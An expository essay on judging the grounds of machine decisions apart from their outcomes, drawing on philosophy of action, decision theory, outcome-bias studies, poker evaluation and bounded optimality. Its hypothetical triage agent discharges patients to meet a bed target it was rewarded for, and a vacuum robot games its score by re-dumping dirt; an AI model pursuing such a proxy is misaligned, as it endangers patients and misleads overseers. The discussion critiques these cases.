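# Judging the grounds of machine decisions apart from their outcomes

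## Decisions, outcomes and grounds

The ground, or basis, of a decision is whatever the decision rested on: the information, goals, rules or features that led the agent to choose as it did. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including any effects of luck. A decision's ground and its outcome often differ in quality. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still driven badly, and a surgeon can lose a patient in an operation that was right to attempt. Courts and hospitals have long experience of judging the grounds of human decisions apart from their outcomes. Software now makes or prepares decisions about loans, job applications and medical care, and the grounds of these decisions are harder to judge because it is not obvious what a machine's decision rests on, or even what "rests on" means for a machine. Researchers in decision theory (the study of rational choice), computer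 science and the philosophy of action (the study of what it is to do something for a reason) have addressed these questions but disagree about the answers.

Suppose a software agent does triage in a hospital emergency department, deciding which patients need a bed and which can go home. A 50-year-old man comes in with chest pain. His heart tracing is normal, and so are two blood tests for heart damage, taken some hours apart. The agent sends him home. The case could then continue in four ways.

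1. The agent sends him home because the tests make a heart attack very unlikely. He has a strained muscle and is fine by the weekend.
2. The agent sends him home because the tests make a heart attack very unlikely. He is one of the few patients whom such tests miss, and he has a heart attack that night.
3. The agent sends him home because the department is short of its target for free beds. He has a strained muscle and is fine by the weekend.
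4. The agent sends him home because the department is short of its target for free beds. He has a heart attack that night.

The tests and the choice, meaning the option the agent took from those open to it, are the same every time. A cardiologist with the chart in hand could defend that choice every time. (Decision theory can score the choice by its expected utility, which is the total value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.) Only the outcome and the ground vary, and they vary independently.

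An auditor who sorts the cases by outcome will therefore group the careful discharge with the one made to meet a bed target when both went well, and an auditor who reviews the charts will pass all four. To tell the careful agent from the one chasing a target, an auditor has to find out why each chose as it did.

When the agent sends the man home to meet its target and he has a heart attack, the target makes no difference to the outcome, though it is easy to blame. A careful agent with the same chart would also have sent him home, and he would have had the same heart attack. The target is still a bad ground for the decision, and it will make a difference to some other patient, whose blood test is abnormal on an evening when beds are short.

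### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three meanings of "the reason" for an action. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action, whether or not it motivated anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on, whether or not it was a good one. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action occurred, including causes the agent never considered.

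The Encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but it would not be the reason she acted on.

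The bed-target discharges have the same structure. The clean tests are a normative reason to send the man home in all four versions. They are the motivating reason only where the agent relied on them; in the other versions, the motivating reason is that the discharge will help meet the target. (Whether a machine can act in light of anything is a separate dispute, and a reader who doubts that it can may imagine a human nurse in the agent's place for now.) Suppose the developers rewarded the agent during training for every bed it freed. That fact explains the bed-target discharges, but it is only an explanatory reason because the agent did not weigh it.

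A bed shortage is a harder case than a husband's company because it can be a legitimate reason. The next patient may need the bed more. Such a reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it favours an option but stronger reasons can outweigh it. In the bed-target versions, the fault is that the decision was based only on the target and not on the state of the man's heart.

Older writing tended to merge motivating and explanatory reasons. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues for keeping them apart. Fred may give a lot to charity because he is generous, but he does not see his own generosity as a reason to give. Angie's forgetting about a party explains why she missed it, but it cannot have been her reason for staying away. Alvarez also insists that the three kinds of reasons are three roles, which the same fact can play. In the careful discharge, the clean tests play all three roles,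 since they favour sending the man home, the agent acts on them, and they explain what it did.

Mistakes separate the roles in another way. Othello kills Desdemona over her supposed infidelity. The supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but there was no actual infidelity to count in favour of anything. Similarly, if a hospital laboratory swaps two blood samples, the agent might discharge a man on the basis of somebody else's clean result. Its ground would be false, even though it could not have detected the error.

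The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Judith Thomson's case of a person who comes home, flips a light switch and, by a freak coincidence nobody could foresee, badly burns a neighbour. Thomson held that the person ought not to have flipped the switch. Many people find that hard to accept, and one response is to allow two verdicts, one relative to all the facts and another relative to what the person knew. The Encyclopedia connects the second verdict with assessments of rationality, merit and culpability. On this view, if an agent discharges a man from hospital because his tests are clean and he then has a heart attack, he should have stayed, given all the facts, but the agent did nothing wrong, given what it knew.

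### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant gave a version of the bed-target case in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. As the philosopher Velleman retells it, one shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. Another would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Customers get the correct change from both, as duty requires, but Kant held that only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth, because only he acts from duty.

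Velleman counts Kant's view of moral worth among the most puzzling claims in the book, since it seems to put a special value on doing one's duty when one doesn't want to. But one can reject that view and still worry about the businesslike shopkeeper, who is honest only as long as honesty brings in trade. He might shortchange a tourist who can't tell the local coins apart and will never come back.

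### Anscombe's "Why?" and Davidson's "because"

The obvious way to learn the grounds of an action is to ask the person who did it. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) used this practice to explain what an intentional action is. She held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes three ways the question "Why?" can fail to apply to something a person does. The agent may not have known what she was doing, like a gardener who sprays the lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. The movement may have been involuntary, like the jerk of the body as one falls asleep. Or the answer may give only evidence or a cause, as in "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", where being startled caused the movement but was not the speaker's reason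 for it.

The gardener did spray the lawn on purpose, so the question has to be asked about the action under a particular description. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man at a pump is moving his arm, filling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. The triage agent's one action likewise sent a man home, freed a bed and, in two of the versions, sent away somebody who was hours from a heart attack. The answer to "Why did you send away a man who was about to have a heart attack?" is that the agent did not know it was doing so. "Why did you free the bed?" can be answered with a reason in the bed-target versions, but in the careful ones the free bed was a by-product.

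Anscombe allowed "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to "Why?", comparing it to the answer "None" when asked how much money is in your pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails. "How much?" leaves room for zero, but "Why are you raising your hand?" presupposes a reason, so "No reason" corrects the person who asked. If O'Brien is right, the question does not apply to some intentional actions, and it applies to as many as it does only because people have certain rational capacities and usually act when something recommends the action to them. This is a useful warning about machines, because a system that produces text can give a fluent answer to every "Why?", even when nothing served as a reason.

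Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" concerns a different gap, between having a good reason for what one does and doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may be aware of both reasons and act on only one. Similarly, the bed-target agent had clean tests in the record that supported discharge, and it discharged the man, but not because of the tests.

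Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. A reason in his sense is a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The reason a person acted on is the pair that caused the action. According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, the main argument for this view is that there is no real alternative. Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by redescribing it or by fitting it into a pattern, but both of the vacuumer's reasons fit the pattern, so fitting it doesn't determine which one the vacuumer acted on.

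Anscombe was among those opponents. As Singh reads her, to give someone's motive is to interpret the action by showing what made sense of it from the agent's point of view, not to say what caused it. Davidson's view became the standard one, but not everyone who shares it accepts the argument from lack of alternatives. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that several non-causal theories have met Davidson's challenge. He instead defends the causal view on the ground that people often do what they have reason to do, which would look like a staggering coincidence if reasons did not cause actions.

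Causation is not enough by itself, however, as Davidson recognised. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused this, but he did not let go on purpose. Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose a clean test result triggers a software fault, and the fault files a discharge order. The result supports the discharge and causes it, and the order would not have been filed without it. Yet the agent did not go by the result in any sense that should reassure the next patient.

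For anyone investigating a decision, the dispute is about where to look. A follower of Davidson will look for the factor that produced the decision and check that it did so in the right way, while a follower of Anscombe will look for the account that makes sense of the decision from the agent's point of view. Both searches should usually find the same grounds when the agent is an honest and self-aware person, but investigators can't assume this when the agent is a machine.

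### Why people assess grounds

The most practical reason to judge an agent's grounds is to predict how it will act in other cases. The careful agent and the bed-target agent treat the man with clean tests alike, but they treat a patient with an abnormal test on a crowded evening differently. A hospital that has counted only good outcomes on quiet evenings will not foresee this difference.

Correcting an agent also depends on knowing the grounds for its decisions. After the heart attack that clean tests failed to predict, the hospital may want to retrain an agent that did nothing wrong, when perhaps it should look for a better blood test. The agent that discharged a patient to meet a bed target does need correcting, but nobody files a complaint because the patient did well.

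Grounds also bear on responsibility. Few people would blame a nurse who discharged the man because his tests were clean, but many would blame one who did it to hit a target, even if the man recovered. If software makes the decision instead, some or all of the blame has to fall on others, and the ground helps to identify them. They might be the managers who set the target, the developers who rewarded the software for freeing beds, or, if somebody swapped the samples, the laboratory.

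In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She asks whether what counted against her was her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her each of these items among the roughly 100,000 numbers that went into the system, along with the network's calculations, but it cannot tell her how the system assessed any of the items, so she has nothing to dispute or correct. She has a complaint even if the score is accurate. So does the bed-target patient who recovered, since the agent never considered whether he was safe to go home.

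These purposes do not all call for the same answer to "Why?". Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, describes a woman who drives downtown to get a haircut. She says she didn't take the train because its schedule had been reduced, and the schedule was reduced because of the mayor's budget. Any of these might be the whole explanation, depending on what the person asking wants to understand. A reason gives the point of an action and need not show that the action was better than every alternative. "His tests were clean" explains why the careful agent sent the man home, even though keeping him overnight would also have been defensible. Raz (2007), in *Reasons*, adds that an explanation is arguably good only if the people it is meant for could understand it. The bank's display of calculations fails this standard. An engineer trying to predict what the triage agent will do may be content with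 a statistical regularity that would be useless to the patient.

That leaves the questions of what a ground is and what makes one valid. In the bed-target discharge, the ground could be the target, the training that rewarded free beds, or some state inside the software that nobody has named. The target might be an invalid ground because it has no bearing on the man's heart, because the hospital's rules forbid its use, or because an agent that follows it will sooner or later send home the wrong patient.

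## Judging a decision by the information the agent had

Decision theory gives the most exact answer to the question of what makes a ground valid. An agent decides well if, on the information it has, no other option has a higher expected utility, and nothing that happens later can change that verdict. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, traces the view to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, whose theories look very different but share this prescription. The expected utility of an option a is

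EU(a) = P(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the world might be in, P(s) is the probability of a state on the agent's information, and u(a, s) is the value of what the option would lead to in that state.

Suppose the man with chest pain still has a 2% chance of a heart attack after his clean tests. A missed heart attack is a loss of 100, and keeping him overnight is a loss of 5 but prevents the loss of 100. The expected loss from sending him home is 2 (2% of 100), so the agent is right to send him home, as it would be at any risk below 5%. It is still right if he has a heart attack that night. If the agent sends home a hundred such men, about two will have heart attacks, for a total loss of 200, but keeping all hundred would be a loss of 500.

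Now suppose his heart tracing (ECG) was abnormal, which raises the chance to 20%, and the agent never opened the file. Sending him home has an expected loss of 20, four times that of keeping him. The agent is wrong to send him home, even though four in five such men will be fine.

One could object that this agent did maximise expected utility by its own lights, since it thought the chance was 2%. But opening the file was also an option, and decision theory can put a price on it. Say one in ten of these patients has an abnormal ECG and a 20% chance of a heart attack, and the rest have practically no chance, which averages out at the original 2%. An agent that never looks sends everyone home, at an expected cost of 2 per patient. An agent that looks keeps only the one in ten, at a cost of 5, which comes to 0.5 per patient. Looking saves 1.5 per patient, so an agent that could have opened the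 file for less made a mistake by leaving it shut. (How much looking and calculating to demand of an agent with limited time is a question of bounded optimality, which belongs to the next section.)

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, argue that an outcome cannot improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant, so it has no direct place in advice given beforehand. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, adds that a score based on outcomes measures the wrong thing, because the agent does not control how the uncertainty resolves. Judging by outcomes also creates bad incentives. A hospital that retrains its agent after every heart attack at home, regardless of what the chart showed, will end up with an agent that keeps every patient in, and will pay 500 where it could have paid 200. Frank Jackson's case of a doctor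 choosing between drugs, discussed in a later section, suggests that judging a decision by all the facts, known or not, is no better.

Software that learns from records must apply the formula carefully. Doctors keep the sickest patients overnight, so in the records those patients may well have more heart attacks than the ones who went home. An agent that took its probabilities from those frequencies would wrongly conclude that a hospital stay raises the risk of a heart attack. Pollock illustrates the problem with a case from Robert Stalnaker, in which smoking is harmless and pleasant, but one gene both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is evidence of the gene, so an agent using the formula with ordinary conditional probabilities would choose not to smoke, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that the action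 would cause the result.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore outcomes, even when they think they should. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation kills 8% of patients, and his physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9%. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though their own ratings had also favored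 decisions that turned out well.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate decisions about bets on a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from −30 to 30. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, the students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even the outcome of the option he rejected affected their judgement.

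In another experiment, the decision maker who won had made the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of Baron's class on decision making whether they would let a fellow student bet on their behalf. In one version, the fellow student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Because the first card was evidence about the unknown deck's mix, switching was a mistake after a win but sensible after a loss. Yet when the student won both times, 13 people became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

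Baron and Hershey's best explanation was that a death during surgery draws attention to the risk of death, which was already an argument against operating. They found some support for this when students rated the importance of each argument, but only for some of the decisions, so it can't be the full explanation.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said that one should ignore the outcome, and they showed the bias too. The rest were neutral or thought the outcome should count, so it is less clear that their ratings were biased. Either they reject the decision theorist's standard, or they had another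 reason to consider outcomes.

There is good reason to judge a decision by its outcome when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Suppose half of a hospital's discharges come from agents that read ECGs and send home only patients with a 2% risk of a heart attack, and half come from agents that skip the ECG and send home patients with a 20% risk. An auditor who cannot see the charts hears that a discharged patient has had a heart attack. The auditor should be about 91% confident that an agent that skipped the ECG sent him home. A good outcome is much weaker evidence, and only lowers the figure from 50% to about 45%. But if the auditor then opens the chart and finds that the agent read a normal ECG, the heart attack provides no further evidence about that agent's care.

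Baron and Hershey accept all this, and designed their experiments so that the judge already had all the information the decision maker had. They also accept that outcomes can teach an agent about the chances it will face next time. Three heart attacks in a week after clean tests might mean that the batch of tests was faulty. In a later article they criticised other research on judging by outcomes for failing to show that judging this way is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether they are wrong to do so.

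Software agents can make the same mistake about their own decisions. Many agents built on language models write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks. Each task offered a choice between a tool that had worked 80–93% of the time and one that had worked 50–70% of the time. In some runs the better tool failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model, given that lesson and the full track record, chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

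Some of those choices may have been defensible, because when the record did not state that failures were independent, a recent failure might be a sign that the tool was currently broken. The effect was about four times as large in those cases. Six models were clearly affected, and five showed little or no effect. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%, so, as with the students, knowing the principle did not eliminate the effect.

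### Poker with the luck removed

An evaluator who knows the chances exactly can calculate the luck and subtract it, which is more reliable than just intending to judge fairly. Researchers do this for programs that play poker, where luck outweighs skill over any reasonable number of hands. The program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

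Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced an estimator that gets far more out of each hand. It works as follows.

1. Start with the chips the program won or lost.
2. Correct for the cards. The evaluator needs a value function, meaning a rough estimate of how much each position in the game is worth to the program. For each card dealt, take the average value over all the cards that could have come, subtract the value after the card that did come, and add the difference to the score. A lucky card lowers the score and an unlucky one raises it.
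3. Correct for the program's own random moves. Good poker requires some randomness, or opponents would learn to read every bet. The evaluator knows how likely the program was to make each move, and so can treat the move like another card from the deck.
4. Average over the private cards the program might have held. Its opponent couldn't see them and would have played the same way against any of them. So the evaluator scores every private hand that fits the play, weighted by how likely the program was to hold it and play it like that.

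Suppose a program wins 10 chips after drawing an ace. The value function assigns +6 to the program's position after the ace, and the average value over all possible cards is 0. The correction is 0 − 6 = −6, so the program gets credit for 10 − 6 = 4 chips.

Burch and colleagues proved that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many hands it averages out to the program's true expected winnings. It is unbiased because the evaluator weights the possible cards by their probabilities of being dealt, so each correction averages zero. This holds however poor the value function is, though a poor one removes less of the luck. A poor value function does not favour either side, and a player cannot raise its score by tailoring its play to the estimator.

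In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the score from about 26 chips a hand to about 8. Correcting for the cards alone cut it by only 18%. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, an evaluator using the full method needs about a tenth as many hands. In a toy version of poker, where the value function was almost perfect, the method removed nearly all the variation. The program Pluribus lost chips overall in an experiment against five human players at a time, but according to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, AIVAT showed that it was superhuman.

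Kim and Sandholm also showed how to abuse the method. They fitted a value function to the Pluribus hands after they had been played, choosing the one that made the scores as steady as possible. The resulting scores had every player winning about two big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other value functions, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player was winning, or that the same player was losing. They advise fixing the value function before seeing the data. The 100 and the 5 in the triage case should also be set in advance, because a hospital that sets them after the heart attack can make almost any discharge look wrong.

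Few decisions can be evaluated as precisely as those in poker. A poker evaluator knows the composition of the deck and the program's strategy, but no hospital knows a patient's true chance of a heart attack that precisely. Even a perfect AIVAT score measures only the average payoff of a way of playing, so two programs that bet identically get the same score even if they bet for different reasons.

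### Same choice, different beliefs

So far the assessor has supplied the figures. The hospital set the loss from a missed heart attack at 100, and by that standard the agent that aimed only to meet its bed target also made the right choice for the man with clean tests. These figures are enough to judge the choice, but to judge the ground, the assessor needs the probabilities and utilities the agent itself used, and cannot infer them from the choice.

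Suppose two agents both send the man home. One thinks there is a 2% chance of a heart attack and counts a heart attack as a loss of 100. The other thinks there is a 20% chance and counts it as a loss of 10. Both expect a loss of 2 from sending him home, which is less than the loss of 5 from keeping him. The first agent sends him home because it thinks he is probably safe, and the second does so because it gives little weight to a risk it considers serious.

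More choices would help, and Savage worked out how much they can help in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, which Shaffer retells in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (2008), a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Savage treated each act as just a list of its outcomes in each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for instance, is "a six-egg omelette if it is good, no omelette if it is bad".

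Savage then imagined an agent with preferences among all such lists, including ones that no cook could carry out. He laid down axioms for these preferences. For example, the agent must rank the acts consistently, and if two acts have the same result in some state, that result must not affect which one the agent prefers. He proved in his representation theorem that an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

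Bets make this possible. An evaluator could offer each of the two triage agents a choice between a prize if the man has a heart attack and the same prize if a ten-sided die comes up 1. The agent that puts the heart attack at 2% will bet on the die, and the agent that puts it at 20% will bet on the heart attack. With enough such bets, the evaluator could work out each agent's probabilities, and then its utilities.

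But the theorem is about how the agent chooses, and the agent need not contain the numbers. A program that looks up every choice in a long table could satisfy the axioms without representing any probabilities. The mathematical description would fit its choices, but the program would not use anything in that description to make them.

A further problem is that the bets reveal probabilities only if the prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose the prize is a free bed. A free bed is worth more on the night the man comes back with a heart attack, so an agent might bet on the heart attack while thinking it very unlikely. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and it is worse than it looks. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. If one replaces the probabilities P with different ones, Q, and adjusts the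 utilities from u to v so that

Q(s) × v(a, s) = P(s) × u(a, s)

in every state, then every option keeps its expected utility, and so does every bet.

In the triage case, a second agent could put the chance of a heart attack at 20%, rather than the careful agent's 2%, and give everything that happens if there is one a tenth of the value. Its chance of no heart attack would be 80% rather than 98%, so it would need to multiply the value of everything in that state by 98/80, or 1.225. The loss from keeping the man would then be 0.5 if he has a heart attack and 6.125 if he doesn't, so the expected loss would still be 5. This agent would match the careful agent on every possible choice. Savage's method would attribute the 2% to both of them, because it uses utilities that don't vary with the state. The axioms don't guarantee that an agent's real values are the same in every state.

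An observer with a realistic amount of data will struggle to work out an agent's beliefs and utilities from its choices. Helzner models an agent that does not always pick the best option, using a number, α, for how closely its choices follow expected utility. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as α rises it gets closer to always maximising expected utility. In simulations, Helzner could recover α quite precisely, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities stayed vague because different combinations of the two could explain the same choices. Adding gambles with stated probabilities should in principle pin down the utilities, but it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%. Helzner then tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles on urns. Changing the models' randomness setting had a detectable effect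 on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. An observer can therefore measure how consistently an agent pursues something without finding out what it believes or wants.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Savage assumed that the agent was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, but is assumed to know exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation. Even this observer can't determine the reward function from behaviour alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some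 planner that connects them. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Scientists often have more hypotheses than the data can rule out, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the hypothesis, and show that some absurd hypotheses are about as simple as any that fit. In the case of the triage agent, these would be:

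- The agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and what it wants in each situation is to do exactly what it does there.
- The agent is perfectly irrational, and what it does in each situation is exactly what it wants to avoid.

A sensible hypothesis is that the agent wants patients to be safe and is fairly good at keeping them safe. A more disturbing hypothesis is that it wants patients to come to harm and is correspondingly bad at harming them. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, and they are about equally simple.

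The result has two weaknesses. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible hypothesis is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the agent's particular biases in detail. The claim about the reversed agent does not depend on that argument.

People nevertheless routinely attribute goals to each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation alone. Some are safe, such as the assumption that hospital software is not trying to kill people and failing. Others are more contentious. When the agent sends home a man with an abnormal ECG, it may be trying to protect patients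 but reading ECGs badly, or it may be reading them well but trying to free beds. The hospital would want to respond differently to these two faults, but an auditor with only the discharge record and no further assumptions can't tell which one occurred.

### Real states or summaries of choice

How much this matters depends on how we interpret utilities. On one reading, beliefs and utilities are real states of the agent that produce its choices, much like the pairs of attitudes and beliefs in Davidson's account of reasons. On the other, they summarize how the agent chooses. Saying that the agent counts a missed heart attack as a loss of 100 then means that its choices fit that number, and it would be a mistake to ask whether the number is actually represented inside the agent.

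The summary reading is attractive because it applies equally to a person, a committee and a neural network, and doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside any of them. Helzner takes this approach, testing whether choices conform to a standard without attributing any particular computation to the agent.

A summary of an agent's choices cannot justify them. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives the example of a stranger who asks for the $5,000 you were about to give to a malaria charity, in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning the universe into a utopia. Most people would refuse. We can represent their refusal as rational by assigning them a utility function with an upper limit, so that no utopia is worth a trillion times as much as saving a life. DiGiovanni objects that this is backwards, because a utility function should represent how much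 someone values things, and those values are supposed to be the reasons for refusing. Similarly, an auditor could fit a utility function to the triage agent's discharges and truthfully report that every discharge maximised expected utility, but this would not show that the discharges were justified.

Clifton (2025), in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, makes the same distinction when discussing how to choose between charities whose long-run effects nobody can estimate. Clifton suggests giving those effects no weight in the decision. A critic might object that this amounts to acting as if the good and bad effects exactly cancelled out. Clifton answers that the process that actually led to the decision is what needs justifying, and that what one acts "as if" one believed is irrelevant. This is a demand about the decision's grounds, which only the real-state reading can meet.

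A defender of summaries can still explain much of what an auditor wants to know. Of the agents described earlier, one believes the chance is 2% and counts the loss as 100, and another believes it is 20% and counts the loss as 10. If a new study convinces both that the true chance is 10%, the first will expect a loss of 10 and keep the man in, while the second will expect a loss of 1 and send him home. A complete enough summary of their choices will therefore tell them apart, and the hospital can correct the first with better evidence but not the second. But if the agent with the exactly rescaled beliefs and values revises its beliefs by the same rule as the careful agent, the two will keep making the same choices as evidence comes in. On the summary reading, they then don't differ at all, so anyone who thinks they do will have to look for the difference in the software.

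## How computer science defines a rational agent and represents its reasons

Programmers can store a software agent's beliefs, goals and rules in files, which an auditor can open to look for differences between two agents that make the same choices. But anyone applying the best-known definition of a rational agent in computer science judges the agent entirely from outside, without using these files.

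### A measure set by the designer

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. An agent is rational if, whatever it perceives, it chooses the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designers built in.

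The designers also choose the performance measure, and they may choose badly. A robot vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it picks up can do well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again, so Russell and Norvig advise scoring it on having a clean floor. A hospital that scored its triage agent by the number of beds it freed would make the same mistake, because a patient who was sent home too early, came back the next day and was sent home again would count as two freed beds.

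Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience with a story about the Champs-Élysées. The narrator sees an old friend across the street, sees no traffic and starts to cross. Then a cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes the narrator. Crossing was still rational, because a rational agent maximises expected performance, and only an omniscient one could maximise actual performance. This is the same as maximising expected utility in decision theory, with the performance measure supplying the utilities.

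To apply the definition to the man with chest pain, an assessor needs the hospital's measure, the medical knowledge built into the agent, the options it had and the chart as it stood that evening, but not the agent's motive. The definition is still more demanding than a review of one discharge, because it covers every sequence of percepts. By any measure that counts heart attacks, the bed-target agent is not rational, because on a crowded evening it would discharge a patient with an abnormal blood test. An assessor could discover this by running enough invented charts through the agent, without knowing its motives. If the hospital's measure is freed beds, however, the agent is rational and the fault lies with whoever chose the measure.

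Testing of this kind can't distinguish agents that respond identically to every chart. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate the agent function, which maps each history of percepts to an action, from the agent program, which computes it. Many programs can compute the same function, and they are all judged the same. Russell and Subramanian intend this, because they care in the first instance about what an agent does, whether or not it thinks at all. They consider planning and reasoning useful only as ways of finding the right thing to do.

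### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian's main complaint about the classical standard is that no real machine can meet it, except in trivial environments. Working out the best action takes time, and the world does not wait. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose judging programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine could run has a higher expected utility:

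l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of M running l in those environments. The designer supplies the utilities, as before.

Their main example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Suppose it has three rules for reading a postcode. Rule A takes 2 seconds, and acting on its answer is worth 0.2 on average. Rule B takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment in the following 10 seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. The figures are Russell and Subramanian's, and they give these results for four possible programs:

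| Program | Next letter after 3 s | After 6 s | After 8 s | Average over all arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

No sequence of these rules averages more than 0.25, so a machine that runs A and then B has as good a program as possible. Suppose the next letter arrives after 6 seconds. Rule B needed one more second, so the machine uses rule A's quick guess and may well send the letter to the wrong city. Taken alone, this is a poor decision, because the scanned image contained the postcode and rule B would already have finished if run on its own. But the engineers have nothing to fix, because any change that improved the result for this letter would worsen the results for others by at least as much.

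Which program is best depends on the distribution of cases. If letters always arrived exactly 8 seconds apart, C alone would be the best program, and a machine that relied on A and B would be badly designed. An assessor therefore has to examine the machine's speed, the distribution of cases it faces and the other programs it could have run, none of which are in a file on one decision.

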